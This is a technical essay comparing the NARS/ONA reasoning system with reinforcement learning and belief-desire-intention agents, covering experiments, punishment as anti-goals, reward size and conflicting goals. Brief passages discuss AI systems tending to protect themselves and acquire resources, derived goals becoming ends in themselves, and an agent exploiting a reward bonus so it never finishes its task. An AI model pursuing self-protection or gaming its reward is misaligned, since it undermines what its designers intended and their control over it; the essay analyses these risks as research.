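Beikmohammadi and Magnusson emphasize the results on the slippery lakes most, where the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. ONA learned to cross these lakes, but Q-learning did not reliably learn to. They conclude from this that NARS is especially promising for tasks that involve chance.

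They acknowledge that other settings might have changed the result. For the Q-learner, they chose the single configuration with the best average across all the tasks, while ONA ran on its default settings except for its list of actions. They think performance with settings tuned to one environment is a poor measure of general ability. Their approach is a reasonable way to test which method needs less adjustment, but it provides only weak evidence that Q-learning cannot handle randomness.

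In theory, tabular Q-learning converges on the best policy for slippery FrozenLake if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. This result applies because the task satisfies the Markov property, meaning the agent's position and action determine the probability of each next position. The small lake has 16 positions and four actions, so the table needs at most 64 entries. Neither version of the study tests whether a Q-learner tuned for the slippery lake would learn the best policy within 100,000 steps.

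The settings in the 2022 version would have made this difficult. Beikmohammadi used a learning rate of 0.7, a discount factor of 0.618 and an exploration rate that fell from 1 to 0.01. The ten-run study chose its settings by a search, so its values may differ, but the 2022 values show how much depends on the choice of settings.

With a learning rate of α = 0.7, the latest outcome makes up 70% of a Q-table entry. The entry is about as noisy as an average of two observations, which is too few to cover the three equally likely outcomes of each action. ONA's revision instead averages all the evidence, which suits a task whose probabilities never change. A Q-learner can do the same if it counts its visits to each entry.

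The discount factor creates a different problem, because it makes the Q-learner's objective reward speed, while the study counted crossings. A calculation for the small map shows that, with no limit on steps, the best policy crosses the lake about 82% of the time. At the start, this policy can push against the left-hand wall, so that a slip can only carry the agent down the edge, away from the holes. With γ = 0.618, that move is worth 0.0016, even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Moving down is worth 0.0017, because it sometimes slips the agent onto a quicker route between two holes. A Q-learner with these settings has to tell the two values apart using noisy estimates, and if it succeeds, it learns to prefer the riskier route.

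Exploration may matter even more. An agent that moves at random crosses the small lake about once in 72 attempts. Under the 2022 schedule, the chance of a random action falls to 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.06 after 300, even if the agent has never reached the goal. ONA instead keeps acting at random until it has a rule worth using, which Beikmohammadi and Magnusson suggest is a reason for its success. If they are right, the FrozenLake results are evidence for a way of exploring that a Q-learner could also adopt, for example by lowering its exploration rate only as its success rate rises.

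The two main comparisons are also not fully independent of each other. In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson thank Hammer, one of ONA's developers, for advice and proofreading. Hammer also co-edited the conference volume that included the paper.

### When the controls reverse

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues in Reykjavik tested what happens when a learner's knowledge suddenly becomes wrong. They used the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and ran it on SAGE, a simulator they had built to compare different kinds of learner. Once a learner kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps over 100 attempts, they swapped the effects of the two pushes. After it had learned the reversed controls, they restored the original ones.

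ONA was compared with a tabular Q-learner and three methods that accept continuous measurements: a double deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with neural networks, an actor-critic learner and a policy-gradient learner. The reversal is a hard test for ONA because its rules about what each push does become false, and it has to unlearn them.

All five learners did far worse immediately after the first reversal. Eberding and colleagues report in their summary that only ONA performed comparably before the reversal and after the original controls returned, which they interpret as a sign that it had kept its earlier knowledge. But they report in their discussion that the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network reached the success criterion faster after each change than in the phase before. These findings may both be true, since the first is about the level of performance and the second is about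 the speed of relearning. Together they don't establish that ONA adapts better.

Eberding and colleagues also tried an extra input that showed which controls were in force. It helped ONA, the deep Q-network and the actor-critic learner, but the tabular Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner never reached the criterion with it. The group suggests this may be because nobody had adjusted those two learners' settings for the extra input.

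The learners received the state of the pole and cart in different forms. ONA and the tabular Q-learner both need each measurement divided into ranges, and Eberding and colleagues divided them differently for each. ONA had four ranges for each of the four measurements, or 256 combinations, with boundaries for the pole's angle about one degree either side of upright, where small corrections matter most. The Q-learner had 2,592 combinations of evenly spaced ranges. Its ranges for the cart's speed were almost 7 metres per second wide, so it could probably detect little more than the cart's direction on a track that ended 2.4 metres from the centre. The other three learners received exact measurements. Only ONA had a third action that applied no force.

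Hammer says he gave both of his learners identical observations because unequal inputs were a weakness of an earlier SAGE comparison between ONA, an actor-critic learner and a deep Q-learner. The number of runs in that 2021 study also varied. Most of the reinforcement learners had 30, the actor-critic learner had ten in the main test, and ONA had five. Eberding and colleagues justify using only five runs by saying that ONA behaves deterministically, although they describe its early exploration as partly random.

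### Changing goals, robots and newer learners

ONA's clearest theoretical advantage is that it can keep its rules when the goal changes, but none of these experiments tests this. Hammer kept the goal fixed and left changing goals to future work, as did Beikmohammadi and Magnusson. Eberding and colleagues changed the controls instead. A suitable experiment would train both learners to open the door, switch the goal to lighting the lamp, and count the steps each needs to recover. It should also include a model-based or goal-conditioned reinforcement learner, since the tabular Q-learner would have to start again.

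No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare ONA with a reinforcement learner, whether with deep learners, changing goals or physical robots. The closest work is Isaev's 2025 dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, which covers a different system. Its learning component, the Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer (NACE), uses parts of Non-Axiomatic Logic to learn how the contents of a grid change after each action, and curiosity drives its exploration. Isaev reports that in Minigrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks, NACE reached a fairly high average reward with considerably less data than most state-of-the-art reinforcement learners needed.

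This is evidence for learning cause and effect from few examples, but weaker evidence for encoding reward as a goal. NACE differs from a standard reinforcement learner in its world model, curiosity and logic, and any of these could explain why it needs less data. Isaev also combined NACE with a NARS reasoner to control a robot called the Explorer. He ran it in the Gazebo simulator and describes it as ready for testing on real robots.

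## How can punishment, reward size and competing goals be represented?

In CliffWalking, the Q-learner lost 100 points each time it fell, but ONA had no event that marked a fall as bad. An event called "hurt" would be easy to add, but deciding what the system should do with it is harder, because a goal in NARS is something to bring about and a punishment is something to avoid.

NARS researchers have often written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt" (¬hurt!). *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) treats negative goals this way. In its example, the goals "door open" and "door not closed" both lead the system to look for ways to open the door. The notation works there because a door that is not closed is a result worth acting to achieve. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Bowen Xu (not Hahm's coauthor, Boyang Xu) shows that the same notation can fail badly for punishment.

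### The light-press paradox

Xu imagines a system with a button it can press and a light that is sometimes on. The system has two beliefs and one goal, shown here with their frequency and confidence:

- (light, press) ⇒ hurt (0.7, 0.99)
- press ⇒ ¬hurt (0.9, 0.99)
- ¬hurt! (1.0, 0.99)

Both beliefs can be true at once. If pressing never hurts in the dark, and the light is on for one press in seven, then 70% of presses in the light hurt but only 10% of all presses do. A sensible agent would not press the button while the light is on, and would have no reason to press it at other times.

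The system, however, makes pressing a goal because pressing usually leads to "not hurt", which is already a goal. It therefore presses in the dark for no benefit. When the light comes on, the belief about the light gives it a reason not to press, but that reason is weaker because 0.7 is less than 0.9. The deduction formula gives an expectation of about 0.85 to the case for pressing and about 0.60 to the case against it. The system may therefore press in the light too and get hurt.

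According to Hahm and colleagues, NARS checks whether a desired event is already occurring before it acts, and does nothing more if it is. This check can fail when the goal is "no hurt", because without evidence of hurt, NAL treats hurt as unknown rather than false. The system usually records "no hurt" only after it has expected hurt and the hurt has failed to arrive. In the dark it expects nothing, so it can still treat the goal as unmet.

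The belief about pressing also leaves out what would have happened if the agent had not pressed. Hurt is rare whatever the agent does, so turning around or taking a key would "lead to" no hurt just as reliably. Ordinary goals have the same problem. If food arrives every few seconds whatever the agent does, it usually follows pressing, so the goal "food" gives the system a reason to press.

### Avoiding an event and preventing it

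Xu traces the paradox to two readings of the negated goal. A goal G! stands for G ⇒ D, where D is the system's desired state, and the negation can apply to either side:

- (¬G) ⇒ D: the absence of G leads to the desired state, so the system should pursue whatever produces that absence.
- G ⇒ (¬D): G leads to the opposite of the desired state, so the system should avoid whatever produces G.

A designer who enters ¬hurt! means that hurt is bad, but the inference rules treat the absence of hurt as something to produce. Before Xu's paper, NAL could not express the designer's meaning because the desired state, D, is a virtual statement whose negation was undefined. Xu defines ¬D as the opposite of the desired state and calls an event that leads to it an *anti-goal*, written G¡. Its *aversion-value* is the truth-value of G ⇒ ¬D. Swapping the evidence for and against turns a desire-value into an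 aversion-value, so a goal with frequency f is also an anti-goal with frequency 1 − f and the same confidence.

It might seem simpler to keep ordinary goals and give hurt a desire frequency of 0. That fails because deduction multiplies the frequencies into the confidence of its conclusion. Every cause of hurt would get a confidence of 0, which means the system has no view on it at all. An anti-goal has a high frequency instead, so the same formula can carry the aversion back to the causes:

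{X ⇒ G, G¡} ⊢ X¡

In Xu's example, pressing a button reliably hurts when the light is on, so the system derives an anti-goal for pressing it with a confidence of 0.80. The equivalent desire-value has a frequency of 0 and an expectation of 0.10, far below any threshold for acting.

Suppose that in the key-and-door room, trying the door without the key now sets off an alarm. The anti-goal "alarm" counts against that action and has no effect on others. The goal "not alarm" would also give the agent a reason to take the key, press the lamp switch or repeat anything else it had done without setting off the alarm.

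An agent with only this rule could hold back from harmful actions but could not take precautions. Xu therefore adds a mental operation called *prevent*, which turns the anti-goal G¡ into the goal of preventing G. To believe that an action prevents G, the system needs evidence that, under the same conditions, G occurs without the action but not with it. In Xu's example, turning on a fan in high temperatures prevents overheating because leaving it off leads to overheating. Pressing the button in the dark prevents nothing, because the system does not get hurt if it leaves the button alone.

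Xu checked these rules on four cases in a minimal system. Each run lasted 160 cycles. The system explored at random for the first 80 cycles and then acted on the goals it had derived.

| Designer's input | What happens when the light is on | What the system derives | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: food | Pressing brings food | Goal: press | Presses |
| Anti-goal: hurt | Pressing brings hurt | Anti-goal: press | Does not press |
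| Anti-goal: hurt | Hurt comes unless the system presses | Goal: press | Presses |
| Goal: food | Food comes unless the system presses | Anti-goal: press | Does not press |

Xu also kept a score of +1 for food and −1 for hurt but did not use it to define the goals. After the exploratory phase, the score kept rising in the food cases and stayed nearly flat in the hurt cases.

The two cases that involve prevention are harder to learn. The system must learn to expect hurt after the light, happen to press the button, and then detect that no hurt follows. One such observation gives the new rule a confidence of only 0.31. The system also needs evidence about not pressing, which it cannot simply observe as an event. Xu supplies a rule that creates the missing statement about not pressing and contrasts it with pressing, so the system does not learn the idea of prevention by itself.

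Xu compares this with an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues. People learned more easily to act for a reward and to hold back to avoid a punishment than to act to avoid a punishment or to hold back for a reward. Xu says the two theories explain this by very different mechanisms, so the match is only weak support for his.

In the four cases, the rules produce the intended conclusions in a simple world with one action. The cases do not include the mixture of 0.7 and 0.9 that caused the paradox, and no run gives the system a goal that conflicts with an anti-goal.

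### The same button with a reward of −1

Xu argues that a negative reward differs from an anti-goal because a reinforcement learner still chooses an action with a negative return if all its other options are worse, whereas NARS can stay inactive. Giving the learner a "do nothing" action, which Xu allows for, removes most of the difference.

Suppose hurt gives a reward of −1, doing nothing gives 0, and pressing doesn't affect when the light comes on. Pressing in the light then gives −0.7 on average, so the Q-learner learns not to press when the light is on. In the dark, both actions give 0, so the learner may still press. This does no harm, and a small penalty such as −0.01 per press would stop it. Even a learner that couldn't see the light would stop pressing, because the average reward over all presses would be −0.1.

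The Q-learner also handles the four test cases. If food earns +1, its entries when the light is on settle at these values, leaving out future rewards:

| Case | Press | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | 1 | 0 |
| Pressing brings hurt | −1 | 0 |
| Hurt comes unless the agent presses | 0 | −1 |
| Food comes unless the agent presses | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the action with the higher entry is the right one. Comparing the two entries already compares acting with not acting, so the Q-learner needs no separate operation for prevention.

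The approaches still differ when every option is bad. Suppose hurt always follows the light if the agent does nothing, and pressing prevents it half the time. The Q-learner presses, because −0.5 is better than −1. In Xu's system, the belief that pressing prevents hurt would have a frequency of 0.5, which gives pressing an expectation of 0.5 no matter how much evidence there is. The system would stay inactive and get hurt every time, so inactivity is a good default only if doing nothing is reasonably safe.

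### Ten coins or one?

In CliffWalking, the reward is −100 for falling off the cliff and −1 for wasting a step, but the anti-goals for these two events can both have a frequency of 1. A designer could try scaling either of the two numbers in the desire-value to represent the difference.

Suppose the room has two levers. The left lever has a 20% chance of paying 10 coins, and the right lever has a 90% chance of paying 1 coin. The expected reward is 2.0 coins for the left lever and 0.9 for the right, so a reward maximiser pulls the left one.

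The following calculation is a worked example, not a published finding. It uses the deduction and expectation functions that Hammer gives for ONA and assumes that each rule's frequency equals its success rate. All confidences are 0.9 unless the designer scales them.

| Number scaled by size | Desire for 10 coins | Desire for 1 coin | Score, left lever | Score, right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (1.0, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.451 | 0.470 |
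| Confidence | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.09) | 0.451 | 0.529 |

For the left lever, the frequency is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 and the confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. The expectation is 0.162 × (0.2 − 0.5) + 0.5, or about 0.451. The right lever scores higher under both encodings, although its expected reward is less than half as large. ONA would also perform a deduction using its belief that the levers are within reach, which moves every score closer to 0.5 but leaves the order unchanged. With a decision threshold of 0.6, ONA would pull neither lever.

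The left lever scores badly because it usually fails. A desire frequency cannot exceed 1, so the frequency for pulling the lever cannot exceed 0.2, and its expectation stays below 0.5 however large the prize is. A prize of ten million coins would score the same as a prize of ten. Lowering the desire's confidence to 0.09 would raise the lever's score to 0.495, because lower confidence moves every expectation towards 0.5.

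Scaling the frequency with reward size creates another problem. By Xu's definition, a goal with a frequency of 0.1 is also an anti-goal with a frequency of 0.9, so a small reward such as one coin becomes something to avoid.

Scaling the confidence works somewhat better when success is likely. If the left lever paid out 60% of the time, it would score 0.549 and beat the right lever's 0.529. But confidence is supposed to measure evidence, and if it also measures prize size, the system cannot distinguish a small prize from a large one that it has little evidence for wanting.

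A running ONA might not learn these frequencies, because the assumption of failure gives failures less weight than successes. With the weights assumed earlier (0.04 units for an attempt and 0.81 for a success), the left lever's rule settles at a frequency of 0.80 and the right lever's at 0.95. The left lever now wins under both encodings, with a score of about 0.70, but it would also win if its prize were only 2 coins. Its expected reward would then be 0.4 coins, against 0.9 for the right lever, yet with desire confidences of 0.9 and 0.45 it would score 0.70 against 0.67. ONA can therefore undervalue or overvalue an unlikely reward, depending on how it counts failures.

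Priority does not solve this either. In ONA, every goal the designer enters starts with a priority of 1. OpenNARS 3.1.0 lets the user set a priority for each task, but Wang and colleagues use it to divide processing time, so a higher priority would make the system consider the left lever sooner without improving its score. A designer could add a component that calculates expected rewards and enters the best lever as a goal, but that component would need the numerical rewards that the encoding was supposed to replace.

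### Rewards that add up

Hammer's grid robot collected about as much food with ONA as with Q-learning, so a goal-based system can collect many items. But the total was Hammer's count, and ONA registered each piece of food only as another occurrence of the success event. *A General Theory of Intelligence* allows for this by noting that the same goal can recur, so the system may need to achieve it repeatedly.

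Q-learning adds future rewards to the value of an action, while ONA treats past successes as evidence for a rule. After a hundred pieces of food, ONA assigns more confidence to the rule that moving towards food works, but it doesn't represent a hundred pieces as better than ten.

This matters when an early choice determines how many items will be available later, but not much when the best way to collect many items is to keep going for the next one. Suppose the room contains a chest with one coin and a cupboard with three, and opening either one locks the other. The agent collects one coin per step. With γ = 0.9, the coins in the cupboard are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the coin in the chest is worth 1, so the Q-learner learns to open the cupboard.

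For ONA, both choices lead to "coin in hand". The cupboard may score higher at first, because ONA can credit each of the three coins to opening it and so gathers evidence faster. But confidence cannot exceed 1, so as experience accumulates, both rules approach the same limit and the advantage almost disappears.

The designer could enter "three coins in hand" as the goal instead. ONA would then have a reason to choose the cupboard, but the designer would need to know the right number in advance. A system with that goal gets no credit for two coins and has no reason to collect a fourth.

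The control system in OpenNARS 3.1.0 makes repeated rewards even harder to represent. When it processes a task, it multiplies the task's priority by 1 − h, where h is the extent to which the system has achieved the task. A goal that is 90% achieved keeps a tenth of its priority. This makes sense for opening a door, but in a coin-collecting task each success would reduce the processing time given to the goal until something renewed the goal.

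The closest thing NARS has to a running total is a global satisfaction measure, which the lecture notes *Goal and Operation* describe as an accumulation of the satisfaction levels of recent tasks. It tracks how well the system is meeting its goals, not how many coins it has. Wang and colleagues treat high satisfaction as something like an innate goal that competes with the system's other goals without overriding them.

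### When goals conflict

The usual way to handle several objectives in reinforcement learning is to give each its own reward and add them with fixed weights:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Hammer cites Zintgraf and colleagues' argument that this does not work if the weights are unknown in advance, and that the model must then represent the objectives explicitly. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, argues that a general-purpose system should always have several separately specified goals. Some will be precise and fully achievable, and others vague and only partly achievable. They will often conflict, and the system will not have enough computing power to consider all of them in every decision.

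In Wang's account, before acting on a new goal, the system uses it to adjust the desire-value of the event concerned, and pursues the event only if the resulting desire is strong enough. When goals conflict, the one with the higher desire-value takes priority. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that this is meant to stop the system from acting on one goal and then discovering that it has ruined a more important one.

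Hahm and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose goals are to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears ahead, the system can derive reasons to brake and not to drive. However, "not hitting pedestrians" is the kind of negated goal that Xu criticises. Braking on an empty road is also usually followed by no collision, so the system could derive a reason to brake there too. The anti-goal "hit a pedestrian" would avoid this problem.

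Merging desires in this way resembles a weighted sum. Suppose an errand gives the system a reason to open the door, but opening it would wake a sleeping person, and the system has an anti-goal for that. The errand's desire has a confidence of 0.8, which corresponds to 4 units of evidence for opening the door. The anti-goal has a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to 9 units against. Revision combines this evidence into a frequency of 4/13, or 0.31, and the expectation is 0.32, so the system leaves the door closed.

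If the system now has five separate errands behind the door, each with 4 units in favour of opening it, the total is 20 units for and 9 against, which gives a frequency of 0.69 and an expectation of 0.68. This exceeds a threshold of 0.6, so the system opens the door. Enough minor goals can outweigh a strong anti-goal, just as enough small rewards can outweigh a large penalty. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition has to enforce it some other way.

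ONA, as Hammer describes it, handles conflicts between goals more crudely. It takes one goal at a time from its queue and compares only the operations that lead to that goal. An operation's score does not reflect any harm it might do to other goals, so the order of the queue can determine which operation ONA chooses. Hammer says ONA can work on several goals simultaneously, but leaves the demonstration to a later publication.

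Wang and colleagues describe the overall objective of OpenNARS 3.1.0 as increasing a weighted sum of how far all its tasks have been achieved, with higher-priority tasks counting for more. This differs from a weighted reward because the priorities change with the situation and the system does not search for the action that maximises the sum. The designers use the sum to judge whether a way of allocating processing time is reasonable.

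### The case for keeping objectives separate

The case for separate goals is strongest when the user's wishes change. If the user no longer wants the door open, the designer can remove that goal and keep the lamp goal unchanged, without choosing new weights. Hammer and Lofthouse acknowledge multi-objective reinforcement learning, but say that it does not capture a utility function that changes with the goals. This claim is too strong in general, because a Q-learner could keep one table per objective and combine them with the current weights when it acts. The values in the tables would still assume that the learner follows its old behaviour in later steps, so it might need more training, but it would not have to start from scratch.

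Fixed weights can also rule out a balanced result. Suppose a delivery robot can carry 10 parcels and no letters in a day, 10 letters and no parcels, or 4 of each. If the weights for parcels and letters add up to 1, the balanced day is always worth 4, while the better of the other two is worth at least 5. No choice of weights makes the robot choose the balanced day, even if the user needs some of each. With separate objectives, the designer can require at least four of each. But ranking "parcels" and "letters" by desire would not produce this balance unless the designer added that requirement as a goal.

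Wang also thinks that having several goals can restrain dangerous ones. Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems with almost any goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Wang agrees that a system is likely to form such goals, but says it need not pursue them regardless of its other goals. He would keep them from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming. The example of the sleeping person shows that this may be difficult, because whether other goals restrain a dangerous one depends on how much evidence each has, and that changes with the system's experience.

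With a weighted sum, the designer can see the trade-off between goals in advance. Weights of 1 for a coin and −20 for an alarm mean that 20 coins make up for one alarm. In NARS, the same trade-off depends on desire-values, the decision threshold and the order of processing, so the designer may not know it until the system acts. A reader commenting on *[link] Pei Wang*, a forum post that quotes the 2012 paper's conclusions, objected to the idea of vague goals. The reader argued that if an agent's goals have a formal definition, they are precise, and only people's descriptions of them are vague. The numbers in NARS are precise in this sense, although Wang is right that a system can achieve a precisely defined goal only in part.

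### Goals that change

The lecture notes *Artificial General Intelligence* criticize states, utility functions and reward functions for describing a goal as certain, static and complete. In NARS, users can add goals at any time, the goals' priorities rise and fall, and the system derives new goals from its beliefs. In an example from Hahm and colleagues, finding a power outlet should become more urgent for a robot when its battery is low.

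A fixed reward function can handle that example. If the battery level is part of the state and an empty battery means no further reward, a Q-learner can learn to recharge in time. The reward function stays the same, but the best action changes with the state. A new instruction from the user is harder to handle because it changes what earns a reward.

Derived goals can also outlast the goals they came from. NARS does not keep permanent links between the two, because tracking every link would use too many resources and a derived goal might still be useful for something else. If the designer withdraws "door open", the subgoal "key in hand" can therefore remain active for a while. *A General Theory of Intelligence* uses the term *goal alienation* for the general process by which a derived goal becomes an end in itself. Pursuing that goal can even prevent the system from achieving the original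 one.

Wang considers this inevitable in an intelligent system and often valuable, since people's enjoyment of art and games may have begun in a similar way. He concludes that designers cannot control such a system through its original goals alone, because its experience shapes the goals it derives from them.

A trained Q-learner also keeps taking the key for a while after the door stops giving a reward. But each time it opens the door without reward, it lowers the entry for opening the door, and later the entry for taking the key. NARS does not correct a leftover goal this way, because taking the key still results in having the key, so every attempt adds evidence that the plan works. The goal disappears only if its priority decays, newer goals push it out of the queue, or the system learns that having the key leads to something it should avoid.

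## Where does reward enter agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions?

NARS works out its own plans, but many symbolic agents follow plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The best-known design for them is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. *Beliefs* are what the agent takes to be true, *desires* are conditions it would like to bring about, and *intentions* are the desires it has committed to. A BDI agent can work without reward, so researchers who want it to learn from reward must decide which part of the agent the reward should affect.

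### From percept to plan

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Sensors deliver *percepts*, and a belief revision function updates the agent's beliefs while keeping them consistent.
2. An option generation function produces desires from the beliefs and the current intentions.
3. A filter turns some desires into intentions. Desires may contradict one another, but intentions may not.
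4. The agent selects a plan for an intention and acts on it, which leads to new percepts.

Computing new plans is expensive, so the programmer usually supplies a library of them and the agent only has to choose, as Bosello (2020), in *Integrating BDI and Reinforcement Learning*, explains. He uses Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. A Jason plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, a context that specifies when the plan applies, and a body that lists the steps. Two plans are enough for the key-and-door room:

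```
+!open_door : key_in_hand     <- try_door.
+!open_door : not key_in_hand <- take_key; !open_door.
```

Both plans respond to the goal `open_door`. The context follows the colon and the body follows the arrow. At first only the second plan applies, so the agent takes the key and sets itself the same goal again. Now the first plan applies, and the agent opens the door on its first attempt. But the agent cannot learn from failure, so if the programmer had swapped the two contexts by mistake, it would try the locked door without the key every time.

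A reward can enter this cycle as a belief that the agent computes from its percepts, as a score that helps it choose between plans, or as a signal to a separate learner that works out how to achieve a goal. Many systems combine these.

### Hard plans and soft plans

Bosello and Ricci (2019), in *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents*, combine a reward computed from beliefs with a separate learner. Their system, Jason-RL, lets a programmer write some plans in full (*hard plans*) and leave the agent to learn others through reinforcement learning (*soft plans*). Hard plans can call soft plans, and soft plans can call hard ones. For each goal with a soft plan, the programmer declares what the learner observes, what earns a reward, when an attempt ends and which actions are available. In this style, the room becomes:

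```
rl_observe(open_door, [key_in_hand, door_open]).
rl_reward(open_door, 1) :- door_open.
rl_terminal(open_door) :- door_open.

@action1[rl_goal(open_door)] +!take_key <- take_key.
@action2[rl_goal(open_door)] +!try_door <- try_door.

+!open_door <- rl.execute(open_door).
```

In the first three lines, `open_door` names the goal and `door_open` is a belief. The sign `:-` means "if", so the learner gets a reward of 1 if the agent believes that the door is open. The same belief ends the attempt. The next two lines make taking the key and trying the door available for this goal. The last line is a hard plan that runs one attempt of the soft plan.

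The programmer also sets the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of exploration. Jason-RL can use different learning algorithms, but Bosello and Ricci implemented SARSA. SARSA updates its values as Q-learning does, but uses the entry for the action the learner chooses next instead of the highest entry. Exploration therefore lowers SARSA's values. With γ = 0.9 and a random choice 22% of the time, the value of taking the key settles at about 0.89 instead of 0.9. It approaches 0.9 as exploration falls.

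Leaving `key_in_hand` out of the observations would break the Markov property for the learner, even though the agent believed it had the key. The programmer can also make learning easier by adding contexts to the actions. If taking the key required not having it, and trying the door required having it, each state would offer only one action and the agent would have nothing left to learn.

Writing rewards as rules over beliefs creates a risk of its own. Jason-RL adds up the rewards from every rule whose condition currently holds, so a reward for a lasting condition arrives at every step. Suppose the programmer tries to help by adding a reward of 0.5 for having the key:

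```
rl_reward(open_door, 0.5) :- key_in_hand.
```

Once the agent has the key, opening the door earns 1.5 and ends the attempt. Keeping the door shut earns 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent therefore learns to hold the key and never open the door. Any bonus above about 0.11 has this effect when γ is 0.9. To reward the agent for getting the key, rather than for having it, a programmer has to write a condition that holds only at the moment the agent gets it.

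### Using the learner's forecast to choose a plan

A hard plan's context can include the learner's expected return from the current state. In the room, the programmer could have the agent run the soft plan if the expected return is at least 0.8 and the two hard plans otherwise. Before training, the expected return is 0, so the agent would use the hard plans. After training, it is about 0.9 without the key and 1 with it, so the agent would use the soft plan.

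The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards and the distance to the goal. In Bosello's example grid, reaching the finish gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives −1. His program keeps training until the expected return reaches 10. With γ = 0.9, however, the best possible return from two steps away is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so only a position next to the finish could meet the condition. A working program would need a lower threshold.

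Jason-RL handles only *achievement goals*, which the agent can complete. Bosello and Ricci say that *maintenance goals*, such as keeping a door shut, would require a different way of dividing experience into attempts.

### A small grid and a model car

Bosello and Ricci tested the system on grids of about 5 × 5 cells, where the agent started in a random cell and had to reach a fixed target. Over five trials, the agent learned a policy in about 1,000 attempts and came close to the shortest paths after about 5,000, once exploration had fallen below 5%. They say the task was only a test of the software and was too small to measure performance or scalability.

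The symbolic part has a larger role in Bosello's driving experiment. A simulated car has to follow a track to a junction and then turn left or go straight on, depending on which of two targets it is given. Hard plans choose the route. There are three soft plans, one for following the street, one for turning left at the junction and one for going straight on. Each soft plan uses a neural network whose input is 20 values, which Bosello obtained by averaging distance readings from a laser scanner.

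The readings at the junction are the same for both targets, so a learner with only those readings could not know which way to go. The hard plans solve this by calling a different soft plan for each direction, so the learner does not need to know the target, which is the hidden part of the state.

The reward combines a signal from the simulator with rules over the agent's beliefs. The simulator gives 0.2 for moving forward and 0.05 for turning, which discourages zigzagging. The rules add 50 for reaching the next waypoint and subtract 50 for reaching a wrong one. In the program that Bosello prints, a near-crash triggers the emergency brake and ends the attempt but has no separate penalty. If the car reaches a wrong waypoint, a hard plan puts it back at the start of that stretch and sets the same goal again.

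After training, the car reached its targets without incidents and took the correct path at the junction. Bosello expects an ordinary reinforcement learner to struggle with the longer route, but left that comparison to future work. He also trained a one-tenth-scale physical car on a simple track, but without the BDI part. His experiments therefore show that the combination works in simulation, but not that it learns faster or drives better than a reinforcement learner alone.

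### Rewards that change the agent's caution

In *Autonomous self-learning agents in 3D virtual worlds*, Dollie uses reward to adjust two of the agent's beliefs instead of training a plan. His R-BDI agent has to kill six predators in a simulated world without dying. Its goals are to explore, perceive, attack and survive, and the survival goal suppresses exploring and attacking while it is active. The two beliefs are thresholds for health and danger, which determine when the agent puts survival first and which plans it can use.

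The agent gets −1 for dying, +1 for every two predators it kills and another +1 for killing all six, so a complete victory gives it 4. Positive rewards make it tolerate more danger and lower health before it retreats, and negative rewards make it more cautious. The update does not identify which decision caused the outcome. A death does not always make the agent more cautious overall, because an agent that kills two predators and then dies gets a total of 0.

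Dollie compared R-BDI with three agents: the same kind of BDI agent without learning, one that treated the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), and one that treated it as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent may not see the whole state. The design called for three simulations of 20 attempts per agent. The score is 1 for a victory plus a term that depends on survival time, kills, successful attacks and successful escapes.

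| Agent | Average kills, out of 6 | Average survival time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-BDI | 5.4 | 236.1 | 1.64 |
| BDI | 5.2 | 323.9 | 1.52 |
| POMDP | 5.0 | 300.4 | 1.19 |
| MDP | 2.3 | 178.0 | 0.77 |

R-BDI did not differ significantly from plain BDI in kills (p = 0.85), score (p = 0.53) or survival time (p = 0.10). R-BDI significantly beat the POMDP agent only on score, and the MDP agent on both score and kills. Plain BDI also averaged higher than the MDP and POMDP agents on score and kills, so the hand-written goals and plans probably explain most of R-BDI's advantage over them. Those goals and plans also left little room for improvement, since plain BDI already killed an average of 5.2 of the six predators.

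Dollie observed that R-BDI grew reckless after several victories, lost, became cautious and then started winning again. He blames a learning rate that was too high and did not fall over time. The tables for R-BDI list ten attempts per simulation instead of twenty. The survival times for the second and third simulations are also identical in all ten attempts, although the numbers of kills differ, which suggests a copying error. The null result for learning is still plausible, but the survival times deserve little weight.

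### A Q-table made of beliefs

A reinforcement learner can also store everything it knows as beliefs. In *Together Is Better!* (2025), Parmiggiani, Ferrando and Mascardi do this with SafeRLJ, a learner written in Jason. Each entry of its Q-table becomes a belief with a state, an action and a value. In the room, one would be `st_act(no_key, take_key, 0.9)`. After each action, the environment sends the agent a new state and a reward, and a Jason plan replaces the old belief with an updated one. Parmiggiani and colleagues call the algorithm SARSA in places, but their update uses the highest value in the next state, which makes it Q-learning.

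This makes the table readable and lets a teacher agent send a value for a particular state and action, which the learner then uses instead of learning its own. Experience cannot change that entry, so bad advice stays until somebody removes it. Although `st_act(no_key, take_key, 0.9)` is a belief in Jason's sense, it is still a forecast of reward, and is no more useful for a new goal than an ordinary Q-table entry.

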